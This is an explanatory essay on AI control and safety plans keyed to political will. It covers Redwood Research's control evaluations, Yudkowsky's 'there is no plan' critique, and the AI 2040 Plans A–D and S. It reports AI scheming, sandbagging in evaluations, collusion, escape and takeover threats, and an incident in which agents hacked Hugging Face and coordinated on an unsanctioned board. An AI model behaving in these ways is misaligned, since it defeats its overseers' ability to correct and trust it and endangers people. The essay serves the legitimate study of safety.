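# AI control as the basis of safety plans for different levels of political will

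## What is AI control, and why plan by political will?

AI control is an approach to AI safety in which a developer uses an AI system in a way that would prevent it from causing a catastrophe even if it were trying to. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, introduced the approach and still does much of the work on it. Its researchers see control as a way to get useful work out of AIs during an early and risky period when nobody can yet reliably tell whether an AI deserves trust, rather than as a permanent answer to the dangers of advanced AI.

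Since 2025 Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, together with several collaborators, have proposed plans based on AI control for different levels of political will. Political will here means the cost and delay that governments and company leaders will accept to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. At the highest level, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance. At the lowest, a few worried employees do what they can inside a company that is racing ahead. The plans are relevant to a 2022 objection that people worried about AI takeover had no plan for preventing it.

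### Misalignment, scheming and takeover

Developers train an AI rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and training can produce an AI that pursues aims they did not intend. This is called misalignment. In a public example of unintended behavior in the summer of 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, the hack lasted several days, and the agents coordinated it on an unsanctioned message board.

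Scheming is a worse form of misalignment, in which an AI hides its aims and works against oversight to gain power. Engineers can fix a fault that turns up in testing. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a capable AI that understood its situation might notice it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer mattered.

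In a takeover, AIs gain so much power that humans can no longer correct them or shut them down. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* condenses notes by Greenblatt and his colleague Thomas Larsen on how a company should handle the period. Its top threat is that AIs helping to build the next generation of models secretly give those models their own aims. An AI escaping onto the internet, the popular picture of a takeover, is fourth on the list. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded with Shlegeris in 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of a misaligned takeover at about 35%. That is one well-informed person's judgement, not a measurement, but it explains the effort that has gone into the plans.

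### Trust, and doing without it

*The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2024) distinguishes two defences against scheming AIs. AI alignment means making AIs that have the intended aims, so that people can trust them. AI control means making sure that AIs could not cause a catastrophe even if alignment failed.

Relying on alignment is like parents leaving a child with a grandmother for the weekend because they have had years to judge her good intentions. Control is like a bank requiring two employees to open the vault, without judging whether either is honest. The essay compares control to computer security, where careful companies assume that some of their staff may be working for an attacker, because it is too hard to make sure that none are.

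A developer can mix the two. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a spectrum from treating an AI as a worst-case schemer to trusting it with everything. A company might trust its AIs on some tasks well before it trusts them on others.

Containing a dangerous AI is an old idea, and many people who worry about takeover had considered and rejected it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt accept most of their reasons. They agree that AIs will be very powerful in aggregate, that scheming AIs would evade detection and collude with one another, and that a proposal that ignores this will fail. But they think companies could, with substantial effort, control the first "transformatively useful" AIs, meaning those able to substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, for instance by speeding up safety research. They do not expect control to work on arbitrarily powerful AIs, so anyone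 who bases a plan on it must also decide what comes afterwards.

### Why control is easier to test

A company can't tell whether its new model is aligned just by watching it behave well in tests, because a scheming model would also behave well in order to look aligned. In 2024, Redwood Research saw no existing technique that solved this problem and thought a technical breakthrough would be necessary.

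A company has control of a model if the model could not cause a disaster under the company's safeguards even if it tried. Evaluators therefore measure whether the model is able to subvert the safeguards, not how likely it is to try, which Redwood Research's *AI Control* presents as the central advantage of the approach.

The company sets up a red team, a group of people who play the adversary. The red team looks for strategies the model could use to cause an unacceptable outcome under the exact safeguards the company plans to use, then trains the model to carry out those strategies. If a red team at least as good at this as the model finds nothing that works, the company has reason to believe the model wouldn't either. The red team also has some advantages over the model. It can think for longer, knows more about the safeguards, and can fail and try again, whereas a model that fails and gets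 caught has probably made its position much worse.

This approach has two weaknesses. The red team has to be as good as the model, which becomes harder to believe as models improve. Measuring the model's ability also depends on its intentions, since a scheming model might underperform on purpose. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think evaluators can manage both problems for early transformatively useful AIs, though not perfectly. If a control evaluation found a chance of catastrophe below 1% for a scheming model, they would guess that the true figure was more like 5% to 20%.

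Even so, control can lower the total risk a good deal, because a scheming AI causes a catastrophe only if both lines of defence fail:

risk of catastrophe from scheming = chance that the AI is scheming × chance that control fails if it is

If the chance of scheming were one in four, a figure chosen only for illustration, the discounted range above would put the risk at about 1% to 5%, compared with 25% if every schemer succeeded. Few people would accept that much risk from a power station, but it is still much lower than the risk without control, and a company could work towards that level without first solving alignment.

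Shlegeris and Greenblatt also count catching an AI misbehaving as a success, because they think proof of a serious problem makes the company far more likely to shut the AI down until it has a credible solution. This assumes that someone in charge would be willing to shut it down. They say a good control evaluation also requires competent, well-resourced people with strong backing from the company. These two conditions are not engineering matters, and a developer may well fail to meet both.

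### From political will to safety measures

Safety takes money and time. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo compares it to seat belts and airbags, which have to make a car somewhat more expensive. With AI, extra tests, repeated training runs and research into what went wrong also cause delays.

How long a developer can delay depends on its lead time, which is the time it can spend on safety before a less careful rival overtakes it. In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies were about six months ahead of China. A company with a six-month lead that stops for nine months lets a rival build the more dangerous system first, perhaps with fewer precautions.

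Political will affects how much lead time there is and whether it is used for safety. Governments that care enough can create lead time by agreeing with a rival that both will slow down, or by holding the rival back. The leaders of a single company can create much less, but they can choose to use what they have. If neither governments nor company leaders are willing, the people worried about AI takeover have only some staff and computing power to work with. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris imagines ten such people at a careless company, with perhaps 3% of its computing power. They could use only measures that needed few resources and did not make their colleagues' work harder, because their colleagues would undo any that did.

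Each level of political will allows different kinds of measures. With several years, a government can hold AI at one level of ability while researchers study it. With a few months, the main decision is when to use them. The ten employees have no extra months, so they can't act on a plan that starts with a five-year pause. Such a plan is also of little use to a chief executive whose nearest rival is twelve weeks behind. Shlegeris worries that too much thinking about AI safety assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead. He thinks it quite likely that, if powerful AI comes soon, at least some of the competing companies will have no more political will than his imaginary one.

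Kokotajlo, by contrast, defends recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably will not listen (quoted by thezvi, 2026, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*). The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because political will can change. The first task Shlegeris gives his ten employees is to gather concrete evidence of the risk, so that others become willing to do more about it. People working with little political will may in this way help make a more ambitious plan possible, but only if someone has already worked out what that plan should be.

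### From four regimes to five plans

In January 2025, Shlegeris sorted the possibilities into four regimes. In the "safety case" regime, developers are so careful that the overall risk would be minimal if all of them behaved that way. He roughly puts the chance that the AIs escape in the first year of deployment at below 1%, and below 5% even if the model tries hard to subvert the safety measures. He doubts that companies under competitive pressure will hold themselves to this. The "rushed reasonable developer" cares about the risk but is too rushed to work carefully or err on the side of caution. The "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. The ten employees work for a company like this. In the "existential war" regime, the developer is fighting an enemy and considers defeat at least as bad as an AI takeover, so it accepts risks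 that would otherwise be unacceptable.

These regimes differ in both will and time, so they do not form a single scale. The rushed reasonable developer has the will but lacks the time, and a careless company with a long lead would have the opposite problem.

The plans got their letters later, in Greenblatt's post *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* of 8 October 2025. This account of the plans is based on Redwood's other writing and on the scenario "AI 2040: Plan A", which Greenblatt and five others published in July 2026. According to thezvi, Shlegeris, who did not co-author the scenario, called it the best summary of the spectrum of possible plans for preventing catastrophe from AI.

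AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a forecast, written as a story. In the story, superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. An American president has to choose among five plans. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that they are ordered by speed, with Plan D the fastest, followed by C, B and A, and that Plan S stops altogether.

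The times in the table are median estimates by Eli Lifland, another author, reported in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). They run from when AI automates coding to when an AI could take over, and they assume the plan begins in early 2029. Lifland says he is far from confident in the exact values. "Handoff" means letting AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing risks and setting strategy, without control over them.

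| Plan | Who acts | How much time | What control is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | The US and China, under an agreement that each can verify | About 6 years | Keeping AIs as able as top human experts secure while they work on alignment |
| B: hinder China | The US and its allies | About 2 years with cyber sabotage alone, about 3 with physical attacks | The same as in Plan C, for longer, and keeping hold of AIs that work on weapons |
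| C: burn the lead | A responsible leading company with a lead of 1 to 12 months | About 1.1 years | Preventing a catastrophe before handoff and getting honest safety work out of the AIs |
| D: race | A small safety team in a company that will not slow down | About 1 year | Making escape and other serious harm less likely, at little cost |
| S: shut it all down | Governments that halt the development of more capable AI | Indefinite; no estimate | Little, beyond the AIs that already exist |

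Control matters even at the highest level of political will, with six years available. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the argument for the plan's safety rests mainly on control, with the AIs kept in guarded data centres that they could not leave even if they wanted to. The same precautions would not contain a superintelligence, so under Plan A nobody builds one until much later.

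The entry for Plan B is partly inferred. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* mentions the plan only in passing, but lists weapons research among the kinds of work in which developers would have to control AIs. It also extends Plan C to a second case, in which the American government regulates its companies as strictly as it can without losing to China or sabotaging it.

Plan S, a complete halt, would buy the most time. According to thezvi, AI 2040 is sympathetic to the plan but does not recommend it, because it expects that a halt would be unstable and that few people would agree to it.

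Plans C and D are surprisingly close in time. If Lifland's rounded figures are precise enough to subtract, a responsible leader gains about five weeks over an outright race. Most of Plan C's advantage would then have to come from what a willing leadership does within the year, such as giving safety work far more computing power and choosing when to pause.

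## What did "there is no plan" mean, and what would answer it?

The objection that nobody had a plan comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has warned about AI takeover for about two decades. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points on why he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at nearly any mental task, to kill everyone. Item 42 begins "There's no plan." He wrote that in a world that was going to survive, people would have had a written plan decades ago, and it would not be secret. He knew of no candidate plan without "giant visible gaping holes" that he could point out immediately.

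### What Yudkowsky asked for

To answer Yudkowsky's complaint, shortened to "there is no plan", a written plan had to be public and free of fatal flaws that a critic could see at a glance. In item 43 he added that the key people should look for the flaws in their own plans, instead of proposing solutions and leaving others to prove them wrong.

A company can meet one of these demands and fail another. OpenAI did so, in Yudkowsky's view, when it published a post on its approach to alignment research. Rob Bensinger wrote up the reactions of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleagues at MIRI. They disagreed with the approach, which they summarised as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, but they strongly supported OpenAI's decision to say what its plan was. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky thought, as an outsider, that neither company had a plan, not even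 a secret one. MIRI had not shown either company a draft of the write-up. One reader replied that it would be very surprising if the two companies had done very little strategic thinking, but less surprising if they had no clear written document.

Bensinger also explained why a plan can be worth publishing even if events will not follow it. Writing it forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can find inconsistencies and see what must change when new information comes in. The plan can branch where the company expects to learn something important later, and it can leave the sensitive parts vague.

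Writing a plan with no visible fatal flaw is much harder, although Yudkowsky's standard for success was lower than his tone suggests. He would have accepted an AGI that carried out one decisive task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not require a proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly. He also expected that scientists would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

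Yudkowsky argued that the "first critical try" is what makes the problem so hard. Researchers can learn a lot from weak AIs because they can survive their mistakes and correct them. At some point, though, they will run an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned, and a method that worked on weaker AIs will have to work on this one the first time. He expected many of the problems to appear only at that stage, including an AI's deliberate attempts to look aligned.

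Yudkowsky also thought that a developer could not avoid the danger by building only weak, harmless AIs, because somebody else would soon build a dangerous one. He guessed that five other developers would be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer gaining that ability. In his view, an agreement among the powerful would only delay this unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. A plan therefore had to include some act that kept everyone else from building a misaligned AGI, and he argued that any AI able to do this would be too powerful for its limitations alone to make it safe.

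Yudkowsky wrote that confining an AI could work only if the AI was relatively weak. Shlegeris and Greenblatt accept that AI control has this limit, but they count on AIs below it to do useful work. If Yudkowsky is right about how powerful an AI must be to do the decisive work, control will stop working before AIs can do it.

### Do people need a plan?

Some early replies questioned whether plans matter as much as Yudkowsky thought. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered in June 2022 that he thought most worlds, surviving or not, would lack a plan in Yudkowsky's sense. He thought the best worlds would have many very good plans and extensive analysis of how each would play out, but even there the plans might not be the biggest influence on decisions. He guessed that if alignment turned out to be hard, people would do something that did not closely follow any existing plan,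 whether or not they succeeded.

Christiano accepted much of the complaint that there was no plan. He wrote that nobody really had a plan that would work with an acceptably high probability and hold up under mildly pessimistic assumptions. Many people hoped to delay AGI by six months to two years if it looked risky, and had thought a little about how to do this, but he would not call that a plan. He disagreed about what the lack of a plan proved, because he expected to see the same lack in worlds that survive.

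In the discussion that followed, one participant brought up the Wright brothers, who flew even though their plan for solving flight would not have met Yudkowsky's standard. Another answered that Yudkowsky did not object to trial and error in general, but thought it would fail for alignment because of the first critical try. This answer seems right, since the Wrights could repair a glider after a bad landing, but it applies only once an error would be fatal. Before then, a developer can learn by trial and error as engineers usually do, and one purpose of control is to extend that period.

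Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, suggested dropping the word "plan". He associates plans with cases like starting a company, where doing nothing leads to certain failure and several particular things all have to go right. He thought AI risk was different because there was a real chance of avoiding takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries, although he stressed that this chance was not good enough. He thought people needed a playbook instead, a set of measures that would each help somewhat even if the others went badly.

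Karnofsky's playbook has four parts: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. Success in standards might range from a vague voluntary rule that makes leading companies somewhat more careful to a rule that governments adopt and enforce abroad. A careful company with a lead of several months could set its first human-level AIs to work on alignment. Karnofsky considered the AI company the riskiest part, since a company that helps advance AI can do unlimited harm, and he disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic.

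Whether a playbook is enough depends on how things would go by default. Karnofsky thought that the first roughly human-level AIs might be easy to align, and that aligned AIs might then outnumber misaligned ones and hold them in check. Yudkowsky expected nearly certain death on the current path. If Yudkowsky was right, measures that each help a little would mostly make no difference, and only a plan that changed that path would help. Karnofsky acknowledged that people who thought a good outcome was very unlikely by default would want something more like a plan, and he invited them to show him where he went wrong.

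Shlegeris did describe a plan in a 2023 talk. He imagined a company about to build AI that could transform the world. If the company held back, there would still be a large risk of catastrophe from another developer's AI. The obvious approach was to train a model on a vast amount of text and then train it further on people's ratings of its work. Shlegeris saw two main ways this could end in disaster. The model might manipulate its raters, or it might behave well throughout training and turn on them once it had power. He proposed improving the approach by giving the raters AI assistants and by creating fake opportunities to cause a catastrophe that the model would mistake for real ones.

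When he later wrote up the talk, he regretted how relaxed he had sounded. He put the chance of takeover at something like 10–20% if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed such AI within ten years, and he called that totally unacceptable. He had lost sight of how terrible the figure was, partly because he spent so much time arguing with people whose estimates were far higher. He now thought it plausible that people should aim for a total risk of about 1%, mainly by going more slowly at the end and demanding better arguments that the AIs were safe. The plan in his talk was for dire circumstances in which coordination had already failed badly. He still wanted people to work on it because he thought companies would probably do something even riskier.

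A 10–20% chance of takeover is well below the limit Yudkowsky had said he would accept. Shlegeris and Yudkowsky therefore differed mainly over whether a plan of this kind would keep the risk anywhere near that low, not over how much risk is tolerable. Most of Yudkowsky's 43 points are reasons to think it would not.

### The complaint after 2022

By January 2025 other researchers were making the same complaint. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought it plausible that an AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he worried about the lack of detailed public plans for that case, and wrote that models were becoming capable enough that acting without a clear plan would be irresponsible. He wanted the companies to publish detailed plans, leaving out anything secret, so that governments, academics and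 civil society could criticise and improve them. He thought the companies' existing safety policies were a great step in the right direction but not detailed enough.

Hobbhahn imagined a company telling him that it expected to build AGI by 2027 and would carry out any plan he gave it that caused no more than three months' delay. His plan had two minimum requirements. First, the company must secure its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so that neither a thief nor the AI itself could copy them out. Second, it must detect any scheming by the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research, or keep that scheming from succeeding. AI control was one of his main ways to meet the second requirement.

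He thought his suggestions were far from sufficient. He compared them to a plan for a car that at least adds brakes but doesn't yet consider airbags or seat belts. He said the plan was inconsistent in places and did not specify how much risk the company should accept. It dealt mostly with the period before AIs reached human level. He hoped human-level AIs would then do the safety research for more capable ones.

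Some people inside the companies don't think they should have a complete plan. Rohin Shah, who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that claiming a plan for every problem of superintelligence would be "sheer hubris". In the interview, published in June 2026, he said that nobody has identified all the problems yet. His team usually looks between three months and five years ahead. It tries to foresee and prepare for the problems that coming models will bring, and if it isn't ready, the company might slow down, pause or go to governments. For example, the team monitors its models' written reasoning. Shah's median guess was that this would stay useful for four years, and he was already thinking about the broader control measures that would have to follow.

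Shah defended much the same view online when a critic asked whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence. He replied that it made no sense to "have a plan" as people in AI safety use the phrase. If he personally had one, it was to forecast capabilities and risks, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. The critic found this extremely vague and offered to bet, at odds of ten to one, that efforts like the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had an early roadmap of core technical problems, with plausible solutions to try. Shah answered that by this standard DeepMind also had a roadmap, in its long 2025 safety paper.

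Someone else in the exchange wanted a plan to include how likely each line of research was to fail, and what the company would do if it did. Shah doubted that people outside AI safety expect this of a plan, and gave the example of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The critic confirmed that the Baruch Plan had no such provision, but said everyone could see that its failure would lead to a nuclear arms race. The critic had little idea what would happen if DeepMind's methods of oversight turned out to be inadequate, and asked how anyone could judge whether society should let the company go ahead without knowing that.

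This is partly a dispute about the word "plan", but it is also a real disagreement about foresight. Shah accepts that an approach must at some point generalize from AIs that can't take over to AIs that can. He thinks this step is much smaller than the gap between current models and superintelligence, so a developer can prepare for it when it is closer. His method depends on progress being fairly smooth relative to the computing power and labour that go into it, though not necessarily over time.

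That last qualification matters because in AI 2040, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not intervened. On that schedule, someone looking five years ahead in 2026 would already have to plan for superintelligence. Shah doubts that an explosion in AI progress is so close, and if he is right, his shorter horizon is easier to defend. But people who expect one within a few years can't use his argument to put off planning for superintelligence.

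### Why a detailed plan can still be unlikely to work

A company might write everything down and still rely on too many things going right. Michael Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, calls a plan "depth-first" if it is a single path of steps from the present to aligned superintelligence. Each step needs some condition to be true, and the whole plan fails if any of the conditions is false. His example is the same DeepMind paper, which he considers the best plan from any leading AI company. He lists eight conditions and says there are many more:

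- AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
- Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safety measures.
- Google or somebody else can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
- Tests bring out any dangerous capabilities that a model has.
- Google can align the AIs that help with alignment research, or spot misaligned ones easily enough, or manage without aligned ones.
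- The Google of the future spends enough of its computing power on alignment research, even if something else would be more profitable.
- An AI useful enough to solve alignment does not itself threaten humanity's survival.
- An AI that is strong, but not superintelligent, can solve alignment in principle.

Suppose that each condition has a 90% chance of being true and that all eight are independent, so that the truth of one tells us nothing about the others. The 90% is only an illustration. The chance that they are all true is then

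0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

or about 43%. Someone could be confident in every step and still have a plan that would more likely fail than work. For the whole plan to have a 90% chance, each condition would need a chance of almost 99%.

Of course, the conditions aren't really independent. The correct rule for two conditions A and B is

chance that both are true = chance of A × chance of B if A is true

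and the second factor may be higher or lower than the chance of B alone. As Dickens notes, what counts is the joint probability of all the conditions, and the number of conditions is only a rough guide to it. With eight conditions at 90% each, the joint probability could be as high as 90%, if the same event would make all of them false together. It could also be as low as 20%, if no two ever failed together, because each would then take away its own separate 10%.

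The first two conditions probably tend to hold or fail together. A sudden jump in capability would make progress unpredictable and also leave less time to respond, so multiplying their separate chances understates the plan's chance of success. If either of the last two conditions holds, the other is less likely to. The harder alignment is, the more capable an AI must be to solve it, and the more dangerous that AI is likely to be. If Yudkowsky is right that nothing is both safe and decisive, these two conditions can't both hold. Even if each had a 50% chance on its own, the chance of both would then be zero, not the 25% that multiplication gives.

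The 43% also leaves out the chance that people survive even if a plan fails. If they had a 30% chance of surviving a failure, again only for illustration, the total chance of survival would be 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.3, or about 60%. Karnofsky would count on some of that extra chance, while Yudkowsky would put it close to zero.

Dickens proposes "breadth-first" plans, which have more than one way to succeed. A company takes action X, which depends on condition A. It also takes action Y, which works even if A is false but depends on B, and action Z, which works if A and B are both false but depends on C. The plan fails only if all three conditions are false. If the conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the plan would succeed 87.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a plan that needed all three.

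Alternatives help within a long chain as well. If each of the eight conditions had a fallback that worked half the time when the condition was false, each step would have a 95% chance of success and the whole plan would have about a 66% chance. Google's plan already does some of this by combining alignment with AI control.

Fallbacks are worth less if the same thing would defeat all of them. For example, a company in a hurry might neglect both alignment and control. Hobbhahn made a related point when he wrote that a better version of his plan would combine measures with strong evidence that their failures were uncorrelated. The lettered plans partly share this weakness. They cover many political situations, but Plans A to D all use control in the early period, so all four would be weaker if control stopped working at a lower level of capability than Redwood expects. People also can't always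 fall back from one plan to another, since a company that has used up its lead by racing can't then use it for safety work.

The broadest published plan that Dickens knows of is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which considers four possible futures and how each might end well. They favour "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then stop it. On Dickens's reading, this strategy depends on the fewest conditions, but one of them is that governments will agree to it. If the chance of agreement were 30%, the strategy would be less likely to succeed than the chain of eight conditions at 90% each.

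### Four tests for a plan

Plans against AI takeover often fail in more ordinary ways. BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan* describes most of them as wildly utopian, hopelessly vague or silent on the hard parts. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, defines a plan as a set of proposed actions that answers "who does what, when, how and why?" The "why" includes why the people involved would want to do their part. Together with Yudkowsky's demands and the replies to them, this gives four tests:

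- Is it written and specific? Anyone should be able to read who does what and when, and which assumptions the plan relies on. Yudkowsky asked for a public document, and Hobbhahn for enough detail that outsiders could improve it.
- Does it reach superintelligence? A plan does not have to solve every later problem now. But it should say how people get past the first AIs that could take over, whether by aligning them, by handing the work to AIs that deserve trust, or by making sure that nobody builds them.
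- Does it survive its critics? Yudkowsky can't be the only judge, and some critics will reject every plan. A fair version of the test is whether the known objections have answers, whether the planners have looked for flaws themselves, and whether the remaining risk is one that people could accept.
- Is anyone able and willing to carry it out? Someone needs the authority, the staff, the computing power and the time, as well as a reason to act. A safety team can't sign a treaty with China, and a president who could sign one may not want to.

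## What would control add to an international slowdown?

An agreement to slow AI development gives researchers more time to work on alignment, and control would help them get more done in that time by letting them safely use more capable AIs. If nobody can trust or control AIs as able as top human experts, governments have to stop well short of building them, and humans must do most of the research themselves. Plan A relies on developers being able to control such AIs and use them for alignment research for years before anyone has to trust them.

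### How Plan A works

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal, in which the United States and China jointly regulate the most advanced AI so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners and racing ahead. Thomas Larsen, who had the final say on the scenario's content, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

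In the story, an American president proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. One reason it might, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Because the two governments don't trust each other, the agreement starts with things that each can check. In Hamamoto's description of the first year, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, declare them. Within a year, every company with more than about 2,800 has done the same, and each country has sent inspectors to the other's data centres. Everyone stops training new models but can keep using existing ones, and each country installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that no training is going on.

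About 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that their owners could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises Kokotajlo's interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The first checking equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Some of it still needs a year or two of development. Astral Codex Ten puts the share of chips that could stay hidden a little higher, at 1.5%, and reports that the scenario team calculated a secret project using them would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

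Research starts again in 2030 under new rules. Developers publish how they design, train and align their most advanced models, but keep customers' conversations private and model weights secret. *AI 2040* (quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*) explains that a hidden project could use published weights to start an explosion in AI progress, and that without a slowdown only two months would separate expert-level AI from superintelligence. The two governments set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. They also try to make progress come from larger training runs more than from better algorithms, because it is possible to switch off a data centre but not to take back a leaked algorithm.

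By 2035 AIs match top human experts in every field, and the ceiling on their capabilities stops rising. For the next five years, the AIs work on alignment and do much of the world's other work. In 2040 regulators judge that the best AIs deserve trust, and a careful move to superintelligence begins. If alignment were still unsolved by then, the rules would allow the pause to continue indefinitely.

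Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so regulating American companies would slow them as well.

### What control does during the pause

Kokotajlo thinks ten years would probably not be enough for humans alone to solve alignment. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers of human ability, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could do it in a few years. Taken literally, that is 100 billion years of research every year. But he adds the condition that these AIs are in fact aligned and not deceiving anyone.

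Control is for the period before developers can trust their AIs. They first get what useful work they can from these AIs, and use it to build expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every situation. They then give the new AIs most of the alignment research, in the hope that this larger workforce will design systems that people can understand much better, or even prove safe.

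The extra years help because people have to check the AIs' research. A controlled AI might produce a new theory of alignment overnight, but its developers can't rely on the theory until they understand it. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* gives this as a reason not to keep building smarter AIs under control, since developers would have to hold back the AIs' research until humans caught up. Making the AIs faster or cleverer does not remove this delay. Governments that have agreed to slow down can allow more time for it than a company with a lead of a few months can.

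Greenblatt and Larsen use two thresholds to think about where to stop. Min-H is the lowest general capability at which an AI, if it were aligned, could take over safety work and strategy. Max-C is the highest capability at which control still works at an acceptable cost. If Max-C is above Min-H, developers can hold AIs at a level where they can do all the research but can't cause a catastrophe. If Max-C is lower, developers have to either stop at weaker AIs that can help with only part of the research or accept more risk. Nobody has measured either threshold. Even in the story, Hamamoto reports, safety arguments based on control begin to reach their limits at the 2035 pause, so the plan has little margin.

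The agreement also makes control easier. In Plan A, AIs from other companies and countries watch each model, whereas a company on its own might have to use models closely related to the one it is worried about. Different origins probably make collusion harder, though they don't rule it out. Companies that aren't racing also have less reason to adopt AIs whose reasoning people can't read. Because the research is public, Chinese experts can check an American company's safety arguments, and they have a strong motive to find flaws.

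The scenario's figures are a rough guide to how much this could add. Lifland estimates that safety work would get the equivalent of 100 billion H100s running for a year under Plan A, compared with 500,000 in an outright race. The dangerous period is only about six times as long under Plan A, so most of this 200,000-fold difference comes from having more computing power to use. Much of that computing power's value depends on being able to run very capable AIs without a disaster.

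### How likely it is, and how safe

According to the interview summary, Kokotajlo and his co-authors think there is a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens. Hamamoto cites a range of 3–15% from a supplement to the scenario, which is perhaps lower because the supplement defines the plan more narrowly. His table of the supplement's estimates also covers a version of Plan C with domestic regulation. In the table below, the two middle columns are again Lifland's medians, and the last column is the range among five of the six authors.

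| Plan | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: hinder China | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C with domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is confident only that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His colleagues mostly agree about Plan A, giving it a 70–81% chance of avoiding a takeover. They disagree much more about racing, which Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance and Greenblatt 55%. Moving from a race to Plan A would therefore cut the risk of takeover by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's estimates, but by at most 26 on Greenblatt's.

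The gap between 72% and 42% is the 30% of cases in which Lifland expects humans to avoid a takeover but still not get a great future. A few people might use obedient AIs to seize power, for example. Control would do nothing to stop them and might even help them, because it makes AIs safer for whoever is in charge. The scenario relies on published research and on many competing companies to deal with this danger.

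Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens, and compares taking that risk to playing Russian roulette with everyone. His figure is lower than the 19–30% risk of takeover that the supplement's estimates imply, possibly because he had a well-run version in mind. But 15% is in the middle of the range that Shlegeris called totally unacceptable. The argument for Plan A is that the alternatives are worse, which is a reason to prefer it but doesn't make the remaining risk acceptable.

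### Gaining time by hindering a rival

In Plan B, the American government gains time by setting China back. As Hamamoto retells it, the president announces a US-led coalition and merges the main American companies' staff, chips and algorithms into one project under presidential control. Countries that refuse to join become adversaries. Other governments ask how they can check what the project is doing, but the US government won't admit foreign inspectors. The two sides move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president is under pressure either to hand the work over to AIs or to escalate towards war.

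Time gained this way is less useful for safety than the same time under an agreement. A country that has agreed to slow down has reasons to maintain the agreement, while one under attack will repair the damage, hide its chips and strike back, so the American project can't know how long it has. If the project's leaders plan a two-year pause and China recovers in one year, they may have to stop the alignment work halfway.

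Control is also harder. The project has to keep its work secret, so it loses the foreign monitors and most of the outside critics that Plan A would provide. It may also use its AIs to design weapons for holding China back. Greenblatt and Larsen warn in their roadmap that AIs could hijack such weapons, so a failure of control might do more damage than it would in a lab that only studied alignment.

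Larsen, Kokotajlo and their colleagues think that Plan B, done well, might buy more time than a single company could, but they still consider it significantly worse than Plan A or a complete halt. They also worry that a government would carry out the sabotage and then skip the slowdown.

### What if the agreement breaks down?

Plan A could make a later race more dangerous. Factories would keep making chips during the slowdown, and Kokotajlo says that if the deal collapsed, the countries might race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before. Tom Davidson, one of the plan's critics, calls this the problem of "dry tinder". The scenario itself has an even larger increase. If 2,800 H100s are 0.001% of the world's computing power at the start, as Hamamoto reports, the total grows from about 280 million H100s to 60 billion by 2034, more than 200 times as much.

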